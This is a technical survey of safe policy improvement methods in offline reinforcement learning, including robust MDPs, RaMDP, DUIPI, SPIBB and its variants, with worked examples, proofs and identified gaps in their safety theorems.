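### How the same error can affect both policies

An example from Petrik and colleagues shows why it matters whether the subtraction comes before or after the worst case. The example has two decisions in a row. At the first, the baseline earns 0 and a new policy earns 1, and both rewards are certain. At the second, both policies take the same action, whose value v could be anything from −10 to +10 given the logged data. The new policy is therefore better by exactly 1 in every admissible environment.

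The safety test for the robust MDP rejects the new policy because its worst performance, 1 − 10 = −9, is below the baseline's best, +10. The test effectively assumes that v is −10 for the new policy and +10 for the baseline, which can't happen in a single environment. Even the baseline would fail this test against itself. The worst-case gain compares the two policies in the same environment, so v cancels and the gain is 1.

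Without the test, the new policy can be worse than the baseline. Suppose the second decision also offers an action worth exactly 0. The robust policy takes it, because a certain total of 1 is better than a worst case of −9. But if v is +10, the baseline earns 10 and the new policy only 1. Laroche and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their grid experiment, where robust policies stayed in the middle of the grid, which the log covered best, instead of heading for the goal.

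With this extra action available, the second and third objectives also differ. Maximising the worst-case gain still means taking the uncertain action, for a guaranteed gain of 1. Suppose the log's estimate of v is −2 and ζ = 0. Under the third objective, the policy takes the zero-value action 10% of the time, so its gain over the baseline is 1 − 0.1v. This raises the estimated gain from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the guaranteed gain from 1 to 0, because v could be +10.

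### What the worst-case gain can deliver

Besides safety, Petrik and colleagues proved a limit on how far their policy can fall short of the best possible one. The shortfall is at most

2γRmax/(1 − γ)² × (mean error under the best policy + mean error under the baseline)

where each mean weights e(s,a) by how often that policy visits the pair in the true environment. The corresponding limit for basic offline learning depends on the largest error anywhere. An action that neither the best policy nor the baseline takes can therefore have a very poor estimate without weakening the new bound.

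The objective can also leave the baseline unchanged. If the baseline is optimal in one admissible environment, no policy beats it there, so no policy has a positive worst-case gain. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about ARMOR, a later version of the method. ARMOR replaces the L1 bounds with the set of models that fit the log nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The safety proof is the same, and it holds even if the baseline didn't collect the log. Where the log has no data, the learner's safest choice is to imitate the baseline.

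Bhardwaj and colleagues also built a version with neural networks, in which one network searches for the model that makes the new policy look worst against the baseline. They tested it on 14 simulated robot-control datasets, with a baseline that took actions outside the data. They report that the learned policy was no worse than the baseline on all 14 and clearly better on five. However, they counted a policy as "no worse" if its confidence interval overlapped the baseline's, which could hide a small loss. The guarantee also fails if the search doesn't find the worst model.

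### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the worst environment for a single policy is easy. Making a next state less valuable can only hurt that policy, so an algorithm can choose the worst transitions separately for each state-action pair. Minimising the difference between the new policy's value and the baseline's is harder, because the same transitions must hurt the new policy while helping the baseline. Whether a choice at one state-action pair helps depends on the choices at the others.

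Petrik and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard by encoding Boolean satisfiability in it, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Their construction has states for the formula's variables and for each place a variable appears. The opponent sets the truth values by choosing transitions. The new policy's return can fall 2 below the baseline's only if some assignment makes the formula true, so finding the minimum difference would also solve satisfiability.

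This hardness applies even when both policies are fixed and the only task is to find the environment that minimises the gain. It therefore also affects the third objective, whose constraint requires this check. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a stronger result for the closely related problem of minimising worst-case regret. When policies must be deterministic and the model has no cycles, that problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be larger.

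Restricting the search to deterministic policies can also remove all of the guaranteed gain. Suppose there are two possible environments. One action gains 1 over the baseline in the first and 0 in the second, while another action does the reverse. Either action alone has a worst-case gain of 0, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees 0.5. By contrast, *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising does not improve the best worst-case performance in robust MDPs with sets like Ξ.

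### The approximation

The problem is easy in one case, when the transitions under the baseline are known exactly. The baseline's performance is then the same for every model in Ξ, so maximising the worst-case gain is the same as maximising worst-case performance, which takes polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm treats these transitions as known even when they are not. It sets e(s,a) to zero for the baseline's action in each state, keeps the other error bounds and solves the resulting robust MDP.

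They give two reasons for this. The baseline usually collected the log, so its actions have the most data, and model errors for those actions often affect both policies similarly, as v did in the example. In their tests on a simulated website and on battery trading, the algorithm needed fewer samples than the robust MDP to improve on the baseline. But the altered set may exclude the true environment, in which case the safety proof no longer applies.

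Laroche and colleagues left the algorithm out of their experiments for three reasons. If the baseline had some chance of taking every action, all the error bounds would be zero, and the algorithm would become basic offline learning. The algorithm also takes so much computation that its safety is difficult to measure except on simple tasks. Finally, keeping a guarantee requires a conservative safety test, which always failed in their experiments.

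### Lowering the value of uncertain actions

A simpler approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and then solves an ordinary MDP. Petrik and colleagues' reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP) replaces each reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − (γRmax / (1 − γ)) · e(s,a)

No state's value exceeds Rmax/(1 − γ) in magnitude, so an L1 error of e(s,a) can lower the expected value of the next state by at most e(s,a) times that amount. The penalty covers this loss in full, so a policy's performance in the adjusted model is never above its worst-case performance in Ξ. It can be far below, because the penalty subtracts the greatest possible loss for every error.

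In Laroche and colleagues' grid, the theoretical penalty is roughly 100/√N(s,a), while reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Even an action with 10,000 observations would lose as much from the penalty as the goal is worth. They therefore used an adjustable penalty,

κ / √N(s,a)

and found that κ = 0.003 worked well. At 0.004 or above, the policy avoided the goal, and at 0.002 or below it behaved like basic offline learning. A κ tens of thousands of times smaller than the theory requires has no guarantee behind it. They also chose it by measuring performance in the true environment, which an operator who has only a log can't do. Nor does one value suit every problem: Scholl and colleagues settled on 0.05 in one benchmark and 2 in another.

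RaMDP gives two actions with the same count the same penalty, even if one has consistent outcomes and the other varies widely. DUIPI, which Schneegass, Hans and Udluft published in 2010, instead estimates the variance of each action's value. As it computes the values, it also works out how uncertainty in the transitions, rewards and later values carries through the calculation, using the approximation

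Var(f) ≈ Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² Var(xᵢ)

DUIPI then ranks actions by Q(s,a) − ξ√Var(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the estimated value of the action and ξ sets how cautious the ranking is. If the values followed a normal distribution, ξ = 2.33 would give a lower bound with 99% confidence. But DUIPI assumes that distribution, treats the calculation as locally linear and ignores correlations between state-action pairs. According to Scholl and colleagues, the correlations mattered in a test with six states but not in one with 18. DUIPI also starts from a prior distribution over transitions, which gives even untried actions an estimated value. It sometimes chose such actions, and its performance improved greatly when Scholl and colleagues barred them wherever possible.

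R-MIN is a cruder method that Scholl and colleagues derived from R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that gives rarely tried actions the highest possible value so that the learner will try them. R-MIN instead gives an action the lowest possible value, Rmin/(1 − γ), if N(s,a) is at or below a threshold N∧, where Rmin is the lowest possible reward. It applies this rule at every step of the value calculation, so actions likely to lead to an uncertain one also lose value.

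In the first section's example, a poor action succeeded in both of its trials by luck. All three methods can reject it. RaMDP does so if κ is above about 0.58, DUIPI with a uniform prior if ξ is above about 0.8, and R-MIN if its threshold is at least 2. But they would treat an excellent action with the same two successes the same way.

This drawback is common to most modern offline learning, which often subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods avoid poorly covered regions even when the true value there might be high. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, they can in return compete with any policy that the log covers well.

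### Penalise or restrict?

Scholl and colleagues divide SPI algorithms by how they use uncertainty. Many alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it. RaMDP, DUIPI and R-MIN change the evaluation step to give uncertain actions lower values. SPIBB and its variants change the improvement step, so the algorithm can choose only from a set of policies close to the baseline.

Penalising rarely observed actions doesn't tie the policy directly to the baseline. If every action in a state has too few observations, R-MIN gives them all the same value and so doesn't favour what the baseline does there, even though the baseline may reflect an engineer's knowledge that isn't in the log. A penalty can also make the policy avoid a rare action that the baseline relies on, as the robust MDP did in the two-decision example.

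Restricting the policies keeps that knowledge but also the baseline's mistakes. Until the basic form of SPIBB has enough data on an action, it must take that action as often as the baseline does, even if the action looks promising or every trial of it went badly. In Scholl and colleagues' two benchmarks, the penalising methods generally performed better on average, but the restricting methods did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially when data were scarce.

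## How does SPIBB fall back on the baseline where data are scarce?

SPIBB's one rule is that the new policy copies the baseline's probability for an action in any state where the log has too few observations of that action. Laroche and colleagues proposed two versions in 2019. The one with a safety theorem is Πb-SPIBB, where Πb is the set of policies that obey the rule. Later papers usually call this version SPIBB.

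### The algorithm

SPIBB needs a log, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N∧. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log, and build the estimated model M̂.
2. Mark a pair as uncertain if N(s,a) is below N∧. The other pairs are well observed.
3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, compute Q(s,a), the value in M̂ of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy.
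4. In each state, keep the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The probability that step 4 can move in state s is

β(s) = Σ π₀(a | s), summing over the well-observed actions a

Steps 3 and 4 are policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, except that SPIBB moves only β(s) of the probability to the best action instead of all of it. SPIBB must repeat these steps because changing the policy in one state alters the values of the states that lead to it.

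The restriction adds almost no computation. Step 4 takes time proportional to the number of actions, and Laroche and colleagues report that SPIBB runs as fast as ordinary model-based learning.

Laroche and colleagues treat a state-action pair with exactly N∧ observations as well observed, while Wienhöft and colleagues treat it as uncertain. Papers also differ in how they model untried actions, which matters because the new policy must still take these actions as often as the baseline does. Galesloot and colleagues set the probability of every next state to zero, so the model includes no reward after an untried action.

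### One state by hand

Suppose a state has four actions, the threshold is 10, and each action's value lies between 0 and 1.

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | Basic offline learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 120 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 90 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Basic offline learning picks action 3, which has the highest estimate but only six observations. SPIBB marks actions 3 and 4 as uncertain and keeps their probabilities at 0.2 and 0.1. The other 0.7 goes to action 2, the better of the two well-observed actions. The estimated value of the state rises from

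0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.60

to

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.68

SPIBB gains 0.08 over the baseline by moving a probability of 0.4 from an action worth 0.5 to one worth 0.7. The values of actions 3 and 4 don't affect this gain, because both policies take those actions equally often. If action 3 is really worth 0.2 and its six trials were lucky, the baseline's true value is 0.46 and SPIBB's is 0.54, while basic offline learning gets 0.2. If action 3 is really worth 0.9, SPIBB's caution limits it to 0.68, while basic offline learning gets 0.9.

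In 219 visits, the baseline would take action 3 about 44 times. It would be very unlikely to take it only six times, as in this log, so most of the log must come from some other policy. The update rule works the same way for any log, but the safety proof depends on which policy produced the log.

### The two theorems

By the convergence theorem, SPIBB's policy iteration ends at the policy that performs best in M̂ among all policies in Πb. This holds because the restricted problem is an ordinary MDP, which policy iteration solves. Each state has a finite list of choices of the form "give all of β(s) to action a", and each choice has fixed rewards and transition probabilities in M̂. Since the baseline belongs to Πb, the final policy's estimated gain over it is never negative.

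The safety theorem states that SPIBB's policy π meets the SPI guarantee with error probability δ and an allowed loss of

ζ = (4Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π₀, M̂) ]

The first term is a margin for errors in the model, and the bracket is the estimated gain. Raising the threshold N∧ reduces the margin, which halves each time N∧ quadruples, but it also freezes more pairs and so tends to reduce the gain. If the estimated gain exceeds the margin, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an actual improvement.

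Here ζ depends on the estimated gain, which depends on the log, so the user can't set it in advance. To choose a threshold beforehand, Wienhöft and colleagues assume a gain of zero and solve the formula for N∧. The resulting thresholds are so large that users normally pick a much smaller one by trial and error. With the threshold of 10 in the one-state example and δ = 0.05, the margin is more than 4, although no two policies there can differ by more than 1.

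For a fixed Vmax, the margin grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers often treat as the effective horizon, or the number of future steps that matter. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) contrasts this with importance sampling, whose variance grows exponentially with the horizon. The comparison slightly favors SPIBB, because Vmax can also grow with 1/(1 − γ), which makes the margin grow with 1/(1 − γ)².

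The theorem extends an earlier result by Petrik and colleagues, under which basic offline learning is safe if every pair has enough observations. The margin in that result is half as large for the same N∧. But a single rare pair makes the result useless, and in all the experiments by Laroche and colleagues the largest L1 error bound was 2, its maximum. In SPIBB, N∧ is a setting of the algorithm instead of a property of the log, so rare pairs don't affect the margin.

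### What if the new policy meets uncertain pairs more often?

SPIBB fixes how often the policy takes an uncertain action in a given state, but not how often it reaches that state. A new policy could therefore visit states with little logged data much more often than the baseline does.

Suppose the first decision is between left and right. Left succeeds 60% of the time. Right leads to a second state, where the baseline chooses equally between action b, which succeeds 60% of the time, and action c, which succeeds 30% of the time. Going right and then following the baseline therefore succeeds 45% of the time. The baseline goes right in only 10% of trajectories, so its overall success rate is 58.5%.

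In 2,000 trajectories, the baseline goes right about 200 times and tries b and c about 100 times each. With a threshold of 150 observations, left and right are well observed but b and c are uncertain. SPIBB must therefore copy the baseline in the second state, but it may go right every time, ten times as often as the baseline did.

A standard identity, which Scholl and colleagues use in a related proof, shows what matters in such a case:

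ρ(π, M) − ρ(π₀, M) = Σ d(s) · ( π(a | s) − π₀(a | s) ) · Q₀(s, a), summing over all s and a

Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits the new policy makes to state s, and Q₀(s,a) is the true value of taking action a and then following the baseline. For an uncertain pair, π and π₀ give the action the same probability, so the pair's term is zero however often the new policy visits the state. In the example, always going right changes performance by 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.60 = −0.135.

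Uncertain pairs still matter indirectly. The value of going right depends on how well c works, so a bad estimate for c could make right look better than left. If the baseline collected the log, however, the estimate for right can't be very bad. All 200 trajectories that went right then followed the baseline, so their success rate estimates how well a policy does if it goes right and then acts like the baseline. That estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and it would have to be off by 15 points for SPIBB to prefer right to left.

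If a well-observed action often leads to an uncertain state-action pair under the baseline, the log also contains many observations of that pair. If the action rarely leads to the pair, the pair has little effect on the action's value.

### Why the baseline must have collected the log

This reasoning fails if another policy collected the log. Suppose that policy also went right 200 times but then took c only twice. SPIBB still treats right as well observed because its count is 200. But SPIBB's policy would take c half of the time in the second state, and the model's estimate for c rests on only two observations.

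Both trials of c succeed with probability 0.3² = 9%. When they do, the model's estimated success rate for going right is about 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80%, so SPIBB always goes right. That policy's true success rate is 45%, 13.5 points below the baseline. The log has 200 observations of going right, but almost none of going right and then behaving like the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues stated the requirement in a footnote to the proof and tested it on their 5 × 5 grid. When a uniformly random policy collected the logs, SPIBB still clearly outperformed the competing methods, but it was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 trajectories or fewer. This test was mild because a uniformly random policy tries every action often, whereas the example above needs a logging policy that neglects an action the baseline takes regularly.

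### The proof

Laroche and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound in their paper's appendix. Their proof groups steps into options, the multi-step routines that also appeared in the work on long horizons. Each well-observed action has one option, which takes that action once and then follows the baseline for as long as the baseline takes uncertain actions.

When an option reaches a new state s, it ends with probability β(s), and the policy then chooses freely among the well-observed actions there. Otherwise the option takes one of the uncertain actions, each with probability proportional to the baseline's, and continues. In the one-state example, an option that reaches the state ends with probability 0.7, takes action 3 with probability 0.2 and takes action 4 with probability 0.1. If every action in a state is uncertain, β(s) is zero and the option always continues.

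Every policy in Πb is equivalent to a rule for choosing among these options. The rewritten problem is a semi-MDP, an MDP in which one decision can last several steps. Uncertain pairs are no longer decisions in this problem and can occur only during an option.

If the baseline collected the log, every occurrence of a well-observed pair starts one run of its option, which lasts until the baseline next takes a well-observed action. Each option therefore has at least N∧ recorded runs. The proof applies the same kind of inequality as for the admissible set and concludes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated outcome probabilities of every option are within an L1 distance of

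ε = √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2|S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

of the true ones, after discounting for the option's length. The estimated rewards have a similar bound.

Next comes the effect on performance. For each option that a policy chooses, a reward error can change the value by at most εVmax, and an error in where the option ends can change it by at most another εVmax. Later errors count for less because of discounting, and the total weight of all decisions is at most 1/(1 − γ). So for every policy π in Πb,

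| ρ(π, M) − ρ(π, M̂) | ≤ 2εVmax / (1 − γ)

The last step applies this bound twice. SPIBB's policy may perform worse than its estimate by up to 2εVmax/(1 − γ), and the baseline may perform better than its estimate by the same amount. The true gain can therefore fall short of the estimated gain by at most 4εVmax/(1 − γ), the margin in the theorem. As with the admissible set, the bound covers all the policies at once, so the search needs no correction for multiple testing.

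Laroche and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that the margin is twice as large as necessary. An option can collect rewards over many steps, so they replaced the usual limit on a single reward, Rmax, with the larger Vmax.

### A gap in the proof

The inequality applies to complete runs of an option recorded in the log. However, SPIBB uses values from M̂, which combines separate estimates for each step. The proof treats these two kinds of estimate as the same without showing that they are.

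In the example with left and right, the success rate over the 200 complete runs has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, barely more than the 3.4 for the model's estimate. But the two estimates can differ greatly when the log is missing many of the baseline's actions. Suppose right led to a state with 1,000 actions, all of which succeed, and the baseline chose among them uniformly at random. In 200 visits, at least 800 of those actions would never be tried. All 200 runs would succeed, but a model that gives untried actions a value of zero would estimate a success rate of at most 20%. SPIBB would then switch from right to an action that succeeds 30% of the time.

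An error of this kind can make the theorem false. The margin ζ grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions, so the loss exceeds it when there are enough actions and the log is long enough. The gap should matter much less when each state has only a few actions, because the actions missing from the log then have little total probability under the baseline.

Another, smaller problem is that the inequality applies to outcomes defined before anyone sees the data, but the counts in the data determine which pairs are uncertain and therefore how the options behave.

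Wienhöft and colleagues reuse the argument to prove tighter bounds, but they set an option's transition probabilities equal to those of its first step, which leaves out the uncertain actions that may follow. Scholl and colleagues had a related problem when correcting the proof for another algorithm. They wrote that they did not know how to apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values, to values computed from M̂, so they instead averaged the returns that the log records after each state-action pair. Their theorem requires those returns to be independent. It also covers only policies that look no worse than the baseline in every state according to these averages, a condition SPIBB doesn't check.

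### What freezing each pair rules out

SPIBB began as a practical substitute for the constraint in the previous section, which requires a policy's total performance to stay within ζ of the baseline's in every admissible environment. Under that constraint, a sure gain in one place can offset a possible loss in another. SPIBB doesn't allow this because it applies its rule to each state-action pair separately.

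SPIBB rules out some safe policies that the original constraint allows, as the four-action example shows. Suppose the estimates for actions 1 and 2 are exact, while actions 3 and 4 could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. SPIBB gains 0.08 by moving probability from action 1 to action 2. Moving action 4's probability of 0.1 to action 2 as well would lose at most 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03, even if action 4 were worth 1. The resulting policy takes action 2 with probability 0.8 and action 3 with probability 0.2. It is better than the baseline by at least 0.05 whatever actions 3 and 4 are worth, and its estimated value is 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the SPIBB policy. The original constraint allows this policy even with ζ = 0, but SPIBB does not. The constraint would also let the policy raise the probability of action 3 to about 27% by lowering that of action 2.

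Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that SPIBB is not optimal for the original constraint, but it makes the search easy to carry out. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) add that an all-or-nothing threshold may be too conservative. With a threshold of 10, the policy cannot change an action's probability after nine observations, but after a tenth it can drop the action or move all of β(s) to it. Π≤b-SPIBB relaxes this rule by letting the policy take uncertain actions less often, and Soft-SPIBB does so by allowing small changes in either direction.

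Freezing is looser in one respect, however. The admissible set limits the error of each pair separately, so it can include environments in which many uncertain pairs are all much worse than estimated. A policy that visits those pairs more often than the baseline does could violate the original constraint and still belong to Πb. SPIBB's safety argument avoids this worst case by relying on the fact that the baseline generated the log. Galesloot and colleagues note that SPIBB never constructs the admissible set.

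Laroche and colleagues tested when this caution helps, using randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions, and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe by the 1%-CVaR measure, allowing for a modest loss. Basic offline learning and RaMDP did better, both on average and in the worst runs, when the baseline was poor and highly random. Almost any change to such a baseline was an improvement, and SPIBB made too few changes when the logs were small.

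### When every pair is uncertain

If every count is below the threshold, SPIBB cannot shift probability between actions and returns the baseline unchanged, so the true loss is zero. The formula for ζ still gives a positive number because the estimated gain is zero and the margin depends on the threshold alone. If the threshold is zero, no state-action pair is uncertain, so SPIBB becomes basic offline learning and the margin is infinite.

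The same fallback can happen in a single state. SPIBB can change the policy there only if at least two actions are well observed. With only one, β(s), the probability it can reassign, goes back to that action. At a threshold of 10, a state with 10,000 observations of one action and nine of each of the others therefore keeps the baseline's behaviour.

In the extreme case, the baseline is deterministic and takes only one action in each state. The log then has no data on any other action, so SPIBB returns the baseline no matter how long the log is.

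## Do looser versions of SPIBB perform better, and are they still safe?

SPIBB keeps every uncertain action at the baseline's probability, even an action that failed in all of its logged trials. Several variants relax this rule. In experiments they have mostly done better than SPIBB, both on average and in the worst runs, but their guarantees are weaker. One never had a safety proof, and another's proof turned out to rely on a false assumption.

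### Letting uncertain actions lose probability

Laroche and colleagues proposed a looser version, Π≤b-SPIBB, alongside SPIBB. For an uncertain action, SPIBB requires π(a | s) = π₀(a | s), while Π≤b-SPIBB requires only π(a | s) ≤ π₀(a | s). Under Π≤b-SPIBB, the new policy may take the action less often than the baseline, but not more often.

To improve the policy in a state, the algorithm ranks the actions by estimated value. Uncertain actions ranked above the highest well-observed action keep their baseline probabilities. That well-observed action gets all the remaining probability, and every action below it gets none.

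In the previous section's one-state example, the order is action 3, 2, 1, 4. Action 3 is uncertain and keeps its probability of 0.2. Action 2 is well observed and gets the remaining 0.8, so actions 1 and 4 get 0. The estimated value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74, compared with 0.68 for SPIBB and 0.60 for the baseline. The gain over SPIBB comes from dropping action 4, which did badly in its three trials.

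Π≤b-SPIBB can also change the policy in a state where only one action is well observed, which SPIBB can't. It moves probability to that action from any uncertain action with a lower estimated value.

Π≤b-SPIBB loses SPIBB's safety theorem, because the proof requires the new policy to copy the baseline on uncertain state-action pairs. When it drops an uncertain action, it relies on that action's estimated value being roughly right. Suppose a state has two actions, and the baseline takes each half of the time. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1. The log has ten trials of A and nine of B, and the threshold is 10. In 91% of such logs, B never gives a reward. Π≤b-SPIBB then drops B, which lowers the value of the state from 0.75 to 0.5, while SPIBB would keep the baseline policy.

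Such losses are limited because the algorithm can take away only as much probability as the baseline gave the action. If the baseline collected the log, an action with few trials in a frequently visited state is one that the baseline seldom takes. A reasonable baseline usually takes good actions more often than that, so a low count is weak evidence that the action is poor. Laroche and colleagues say that Π≤b-SPIBB lost its lead over SPIBB when a random policy collected the logs because low counts no longer provided this evidence.

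### Spending an error budget

Soft-SPIBB, by Nadjahi and colleagues, drops the threshold altogether. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s,a) · | π(a | s) − π₀(a | s) | ≤ ε, summing over all actions a

Here e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), and ε is a budget that the user sets. Moving a probability p from one action to another uses p times the sum of their error bounds from this budget. The policy can therefore raise or lower the probabilities of frequently logged actions by a lot and those of rarely logged actions by a little.

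SPIBB is the special case where e(s,a) is infinite for uncertain pairs and ε/2 for the rest. The policy then can't change the baseline's probabilities for uncertain pairs, and the budget never limits the others because the absolute changes in a state's action probabilities add up to at most 2.

The table applies all three rules to the one-state example. For simplicity, it uses e(s,a) = 1/√N(s,a) and a budget of 0.2.

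| Action | Count | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the state | | | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Moving all the probability of actions 1 and 4 to action 2 would use 0.147 of the budget and produce the same policy as Π≤b-SPIBB. The remaining 0.053 is enough to move about a third of that probability instead to action 3, which has the best estimated value.

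This extra freedom can hurt performance. If action 3's estimate was too high by chance and its true value is 0.2, the baseline's true value is 0.46 and Soft-SPIBB's is 0.51, which is still an improvement but a smaller one than SPIBB's 0.54. If action 4's estimate was also too low by chance and its true value is 1, the baseline's value is 0.55 and Soft-SPIBB's is 0.51, so the new policy is worse than the baseline.

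Nadjahi and colleagues give two ways to find the policy. Exact-Soft-SPIBB solves a linear program in each state. Approx-Soft-SPIBB repeatedly moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, until the error budget is used up. In their experiments, the exact version did slightly better on average but slightly worse in the worst runs, and these results did not justify its much longer running time.

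### The 2019 experiments

Laroche and colleagues compared six methods on their 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, with γ = 0.95. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. For each of ten log sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, they generated a log with the baseline, computed a policy with each method and measured its performance in the true environment. They did this 100,000 times.

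| Method | Average performance | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic offline learning | Above the baseline, but far from the best policy | Very poor, at times even with large logs |
| HCPI | More cautious than basic offline learning on small logs, slightly better on large ones | Nearly safe |
| Robust MDP | Worse than basic offline learning | Too low to fit on the chart |
| RaMDP | Joint best | Below the baseline on small logs |
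| SPIBB | Close behind the best | Safe, except slightly at low thresholds with 10 trajectories |
| Π≤b-SPIBB | Joint best | Above the baseline |

The robust MDP did badly because its policies stayed in the centre of the grid, where there was enough data to be confident of the outcome, even though that outcome was zero reward. Some states near the goal had few observations, and their random transitions looked risky. The paper's admissible set also allows for errors in the rewards, which would explain how a step towards the goal with little data behind it could look worse than a certain zero. These results are for the robust MDP without its safety test. With the test, it returned the baseline for every log of fewer than 50,000 trajectories, so it was safe but gave no improvement.

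The second experiment used a new random 50-state environment in each run, because a single grid could happen to suit one method. Each action led to one of four next states, and the only reward was for reaching the state that was hardest to reach. A number η set the quality of the baseline. At η = 0.1, the baseline's performance was 10% of the way from that of a uniformly random policy to that of the best policy, and at η = 0.9 it was 90%.

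With the strong baseline, Π≤b-SPIBB scored highest on average, followed by RaMDP, SPIBB and basic offline learning. In the worst 1% of runs, only the two SPIBB algorithms were safe, if some loss is allowed. Laroche and colleagues still consider a normalised score of −0.5 good, although it means losing half the distance between the baseline and the best policy. That distance is small at η = 0.9, so a policy with this score is still 85% of the way from random to best.

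With the weak baseline, basic offline learning and RaMDP outperformed the SPIBB algorithms, which caught up only on larger logs. A baseline that acts almost at random is easy to improve on. It also tries every action often, so the estimates that SPIBB treats as unreliable are better than usual, and copying the baseline instead of using them preserves its mistakes while preventing little harm.

Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the random-environment test, but added a second, easier-to-reach goal after constructing the baseline. They wanted to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB, so the test favours methods that depart further from the baseline. At η = 0.9, basic offline learning and RaMDP again had the best averages but were unsafe. Approx-Soft-SPIBB clearly beat both SPIBB algorithms on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Even in the worst 0.1% of runs, with ε = 2, it fell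 slightly below the baseline only at η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories.

### Why the proof for Soft-SPIBB fails

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, based on two theorems. The first covers only policies that do at least as well as the baseline in every state of the estimated model. A single round of policy improvement produces such a policy, but the full algorithm repeats this step and may not produce one. In their tests, the single-round version was no safer than the full algorithm, and it stayed further from the best policy on large logs.

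The second theorem was meant to cover the full algorithm. It assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next. For some constant κ below 1/γ, every state-action pair must satisfy

E[ e(s′,a′) | s, a ] ≤ κ · e(s,a)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the baseline's action there. The proof needs this because an error in the value of one pair includes the errors of the pairs that follow. Each step into the future multiplies the uncertainty by up to κ and discounts it by γ. The contributions therefore form a series 1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …, which has a finite sum, 1/(1 − κγ), only if κγ is below 1.

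Scholl and colleagues showed that a very simple environment violates the assumption. It has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If the log has N visits to the start, each end state has about N/n, so its error bound is √n times as large:

1/√(N/n) = √n · 1/√N

An uneven split of the visits only makes the average error bound larger. The assumption therefore fails whenever √n exceeds 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, 1/γ is about 1.05 and √2 is about 1.41, so the assumption fails with just two end states. More data doesn't help, because both error bounds shrink at the same rate.

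The assumption is hard to satisfy in other environments too. The pair with the most observations has the smallest error bound, so the pairs that follow it are at least as uncertain, and κ must be at least 1 unless the run ends there. At γ = 0.95, the assumption lets uncertainty grow by at most about 5% per step, and almost any branching makes it grow faster. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the random environments from the 2019 experiments and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no baseline and log for which it held at every pair.

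The counterexample removes the reason for believing that Soft-SPIBB is always safe, but it isn't evidence that Soft-SPIBB is dangerous. Its starting state offers no choice of action, so every algorithm returns the baseline there and is perfectly safe. The refutation first appeared in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group. By then others had relied on the claim, including Simão and colleagues, who cited the Soft-SPIBB bound in 2019.

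### The repaired version

The first theorem was closer to correct, and Scholl and colleagues built a new algorithm around it. Adv-Soft-SPIBB keeps the error budget and adds a second condition in every state:

Σ Q̂(s,a) · ( π(a | s) − π₀(a | s) ) ≥ 0, summing over all actions a

Here Q̂(s,a) is the average logged return after action a in state s. The condition requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in each state, judged by the returns logged when the baseline chose all later actions. "Adv" stands for "advantageous".

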